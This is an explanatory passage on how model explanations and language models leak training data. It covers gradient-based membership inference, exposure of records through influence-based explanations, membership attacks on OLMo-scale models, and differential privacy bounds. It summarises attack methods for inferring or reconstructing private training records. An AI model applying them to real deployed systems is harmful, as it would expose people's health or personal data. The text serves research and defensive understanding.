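Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a network's training data. If a hospital trained a network only on patients with a certain disease, membership alone reveals a diagnosis.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick showed in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) that input attribution can help an attacker guess whether a record was in the training data. Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary away from the training records, so small changes to those records affect the prediction less, and their gradient scores are closer to zero. The attack therefore picks records whose scores vary little. For example, it would pick a record with scores of 0.1, −0.1 and 0 over one with scores of 2, −1 and −1.

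The attack worked on shopping records and on hospital stays in Texas. The classifier for hospital stays was 98 percent accurate on its training data but only 52 percent accurate on new data, so it had clearly memorised a lot of what it was trained on. The attack did no better than guessing on census records and on records of diabetic patients, where the gap in accuracy was small, and it was ineffective on photographs. An attacker who already knew the network's loss on a record gained nothing from the explanation, so explanations are more dangerous when a service otherwise reveals only its decision.

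Explanations can also leak information about photographs. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) attacked 15 explanation methods for image classifiers using only the explanations, and found up to 74.9 percent more leakage than an earlier attack had. Adding noise to the scores, limiting large ones and hiding some of them cut the leakage by 46.5 to 95 percent, while the explanations lost less than 3.3 percent of their usefulness on average. These figures apply only to the attacks they tried, and a better attack could recover more.

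### When the explanation is a training record

Some explanations show users the training examples that most influenced a decision. Because each example is someone's record, an attacker can read it directly instead of having to infer it.

The earlier example of a network that learns the mean of 1, 2 and 6 shows who is most exposed. Its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², and θ is 3. This table shows how the loss on each number changes if one of the three is deleted and the network is retrained:

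| Loss on | Without 1 | Without 2 | Without 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | +1.125 | −1.875 |
| 2 | +1.5 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| 6 | −2.5 | −1.375 | +5.625 |

If the explanation shows the most influential number in each row, asking about 1 returns 1 and asking about 6 returns 6, which reveals that both were in the training data. Asking about 2, the number closest to the mean, also returns 1, so the query exposes someone else's number and leaves 2 hidden.

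Shokri and colleagues tested this on small models with about 2,000 training records. When the explanation listed the five most influential records, 63 percent of the diabetic patients appeared in the explanation of their own case. So did all the children under ten, who made up 0.2 percent of the data, or about four children in each run. Unusual records were not always more exposed. In the census data, 16 percent of Black people appeared in their own explanations, compared with 21 percent of people overall. By choosing queries carefully, the researchers could reconstruct almost an entire dataset if its records had many features.

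Training-data attribution carries the same privacy risk whenever the data are private and outsiders can see the results. Developers can also use influence scores privately to find the records most at risk before releasing a model. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) proposes a fast way to find these records, but warns that deleting them often exposes new ones.

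### One document or a whole collection

Language models are harder to attack, at least for a document that appears only once in their training data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to 1 billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC was below 0.7 in practical settings, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

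Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The developer's own run, which used otherwise identical data, provided a comparison model trained without the inserted documents. Even with this ideal comparison, the main attack detected only 3.8 percent of documents inserted once, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If 1 in 100 candidate documents had been in the training data, about 96 percent of the documents the attack flagged would be false positives.

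Detection is difficult partly because related text has similar effects. Research papers that were never inserted also became more probable, and this increase was larger than the extra gain from inserting a paper. Repetition makes detection much easier, and the attack caught most papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. Pooling evidence also helps, and with 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. A publisher may therefore be able to show that a developer used its archive when a single author can't show the same for one article. Because a single document is hard to detect, a failed attack is weak evidence that a developer honoured a request to delete it.

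These attacks use the probabilities a model gives to words, so they measure what it leaks before anyone explains it.

### A bound that needs no explanation

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record from a trained network, however they analyse it. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

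P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The probabilities come from randomness in training. Engineers usually limit the size of each record's gradient and add random noise before every update. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which tends to make the network less accurate. Many practical versions also add a very small probability, δ, to the right-hand side.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. A membership attack with a false-positive rate of 1 percent can then identify at most 2.7 percent of members, and an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 73 percent sure. Banaei and colleagues' attack identified 3.8 percent, or 16.5 percent when they set a separate threshold for each type of source. A refined version identified 31.4 percent. Without differential privacy, a better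 attack might identify even more.

The differential privacy bound also covers anything calculated from the finished weights without going back to the training data. A gradient heat map of a differentially private network therefore can't reveal more about a training record than the bound allows. A list of influential training records isn't covered, because producing it requires reading the data again.

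Probing a model can show that a deletion failed, for example by recovering an address that should have been removed, but it cannot show that every trace is gone. Exact replay can guarantee that the deleted records contributed nothing to the replayed part of training, though copies may remain elsewhere in the data. The curvature edit and Rakuten's filter have only success rates from tests, so neither guarantees anything about a particular person.

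Differential privacy doesn't reveal what a network has stored, and engineers can't add it to an already-trained network. It also doesn't stop a network from using general patterns to guess facts about people who were never in the data. The bound weakens quickly when information is repeated. If the same address appears in five records, an ε of 1 for each record becomes 5 for the address, so the probability of a given training result can change by up to a factor of about 148 depending on whether those records are included.
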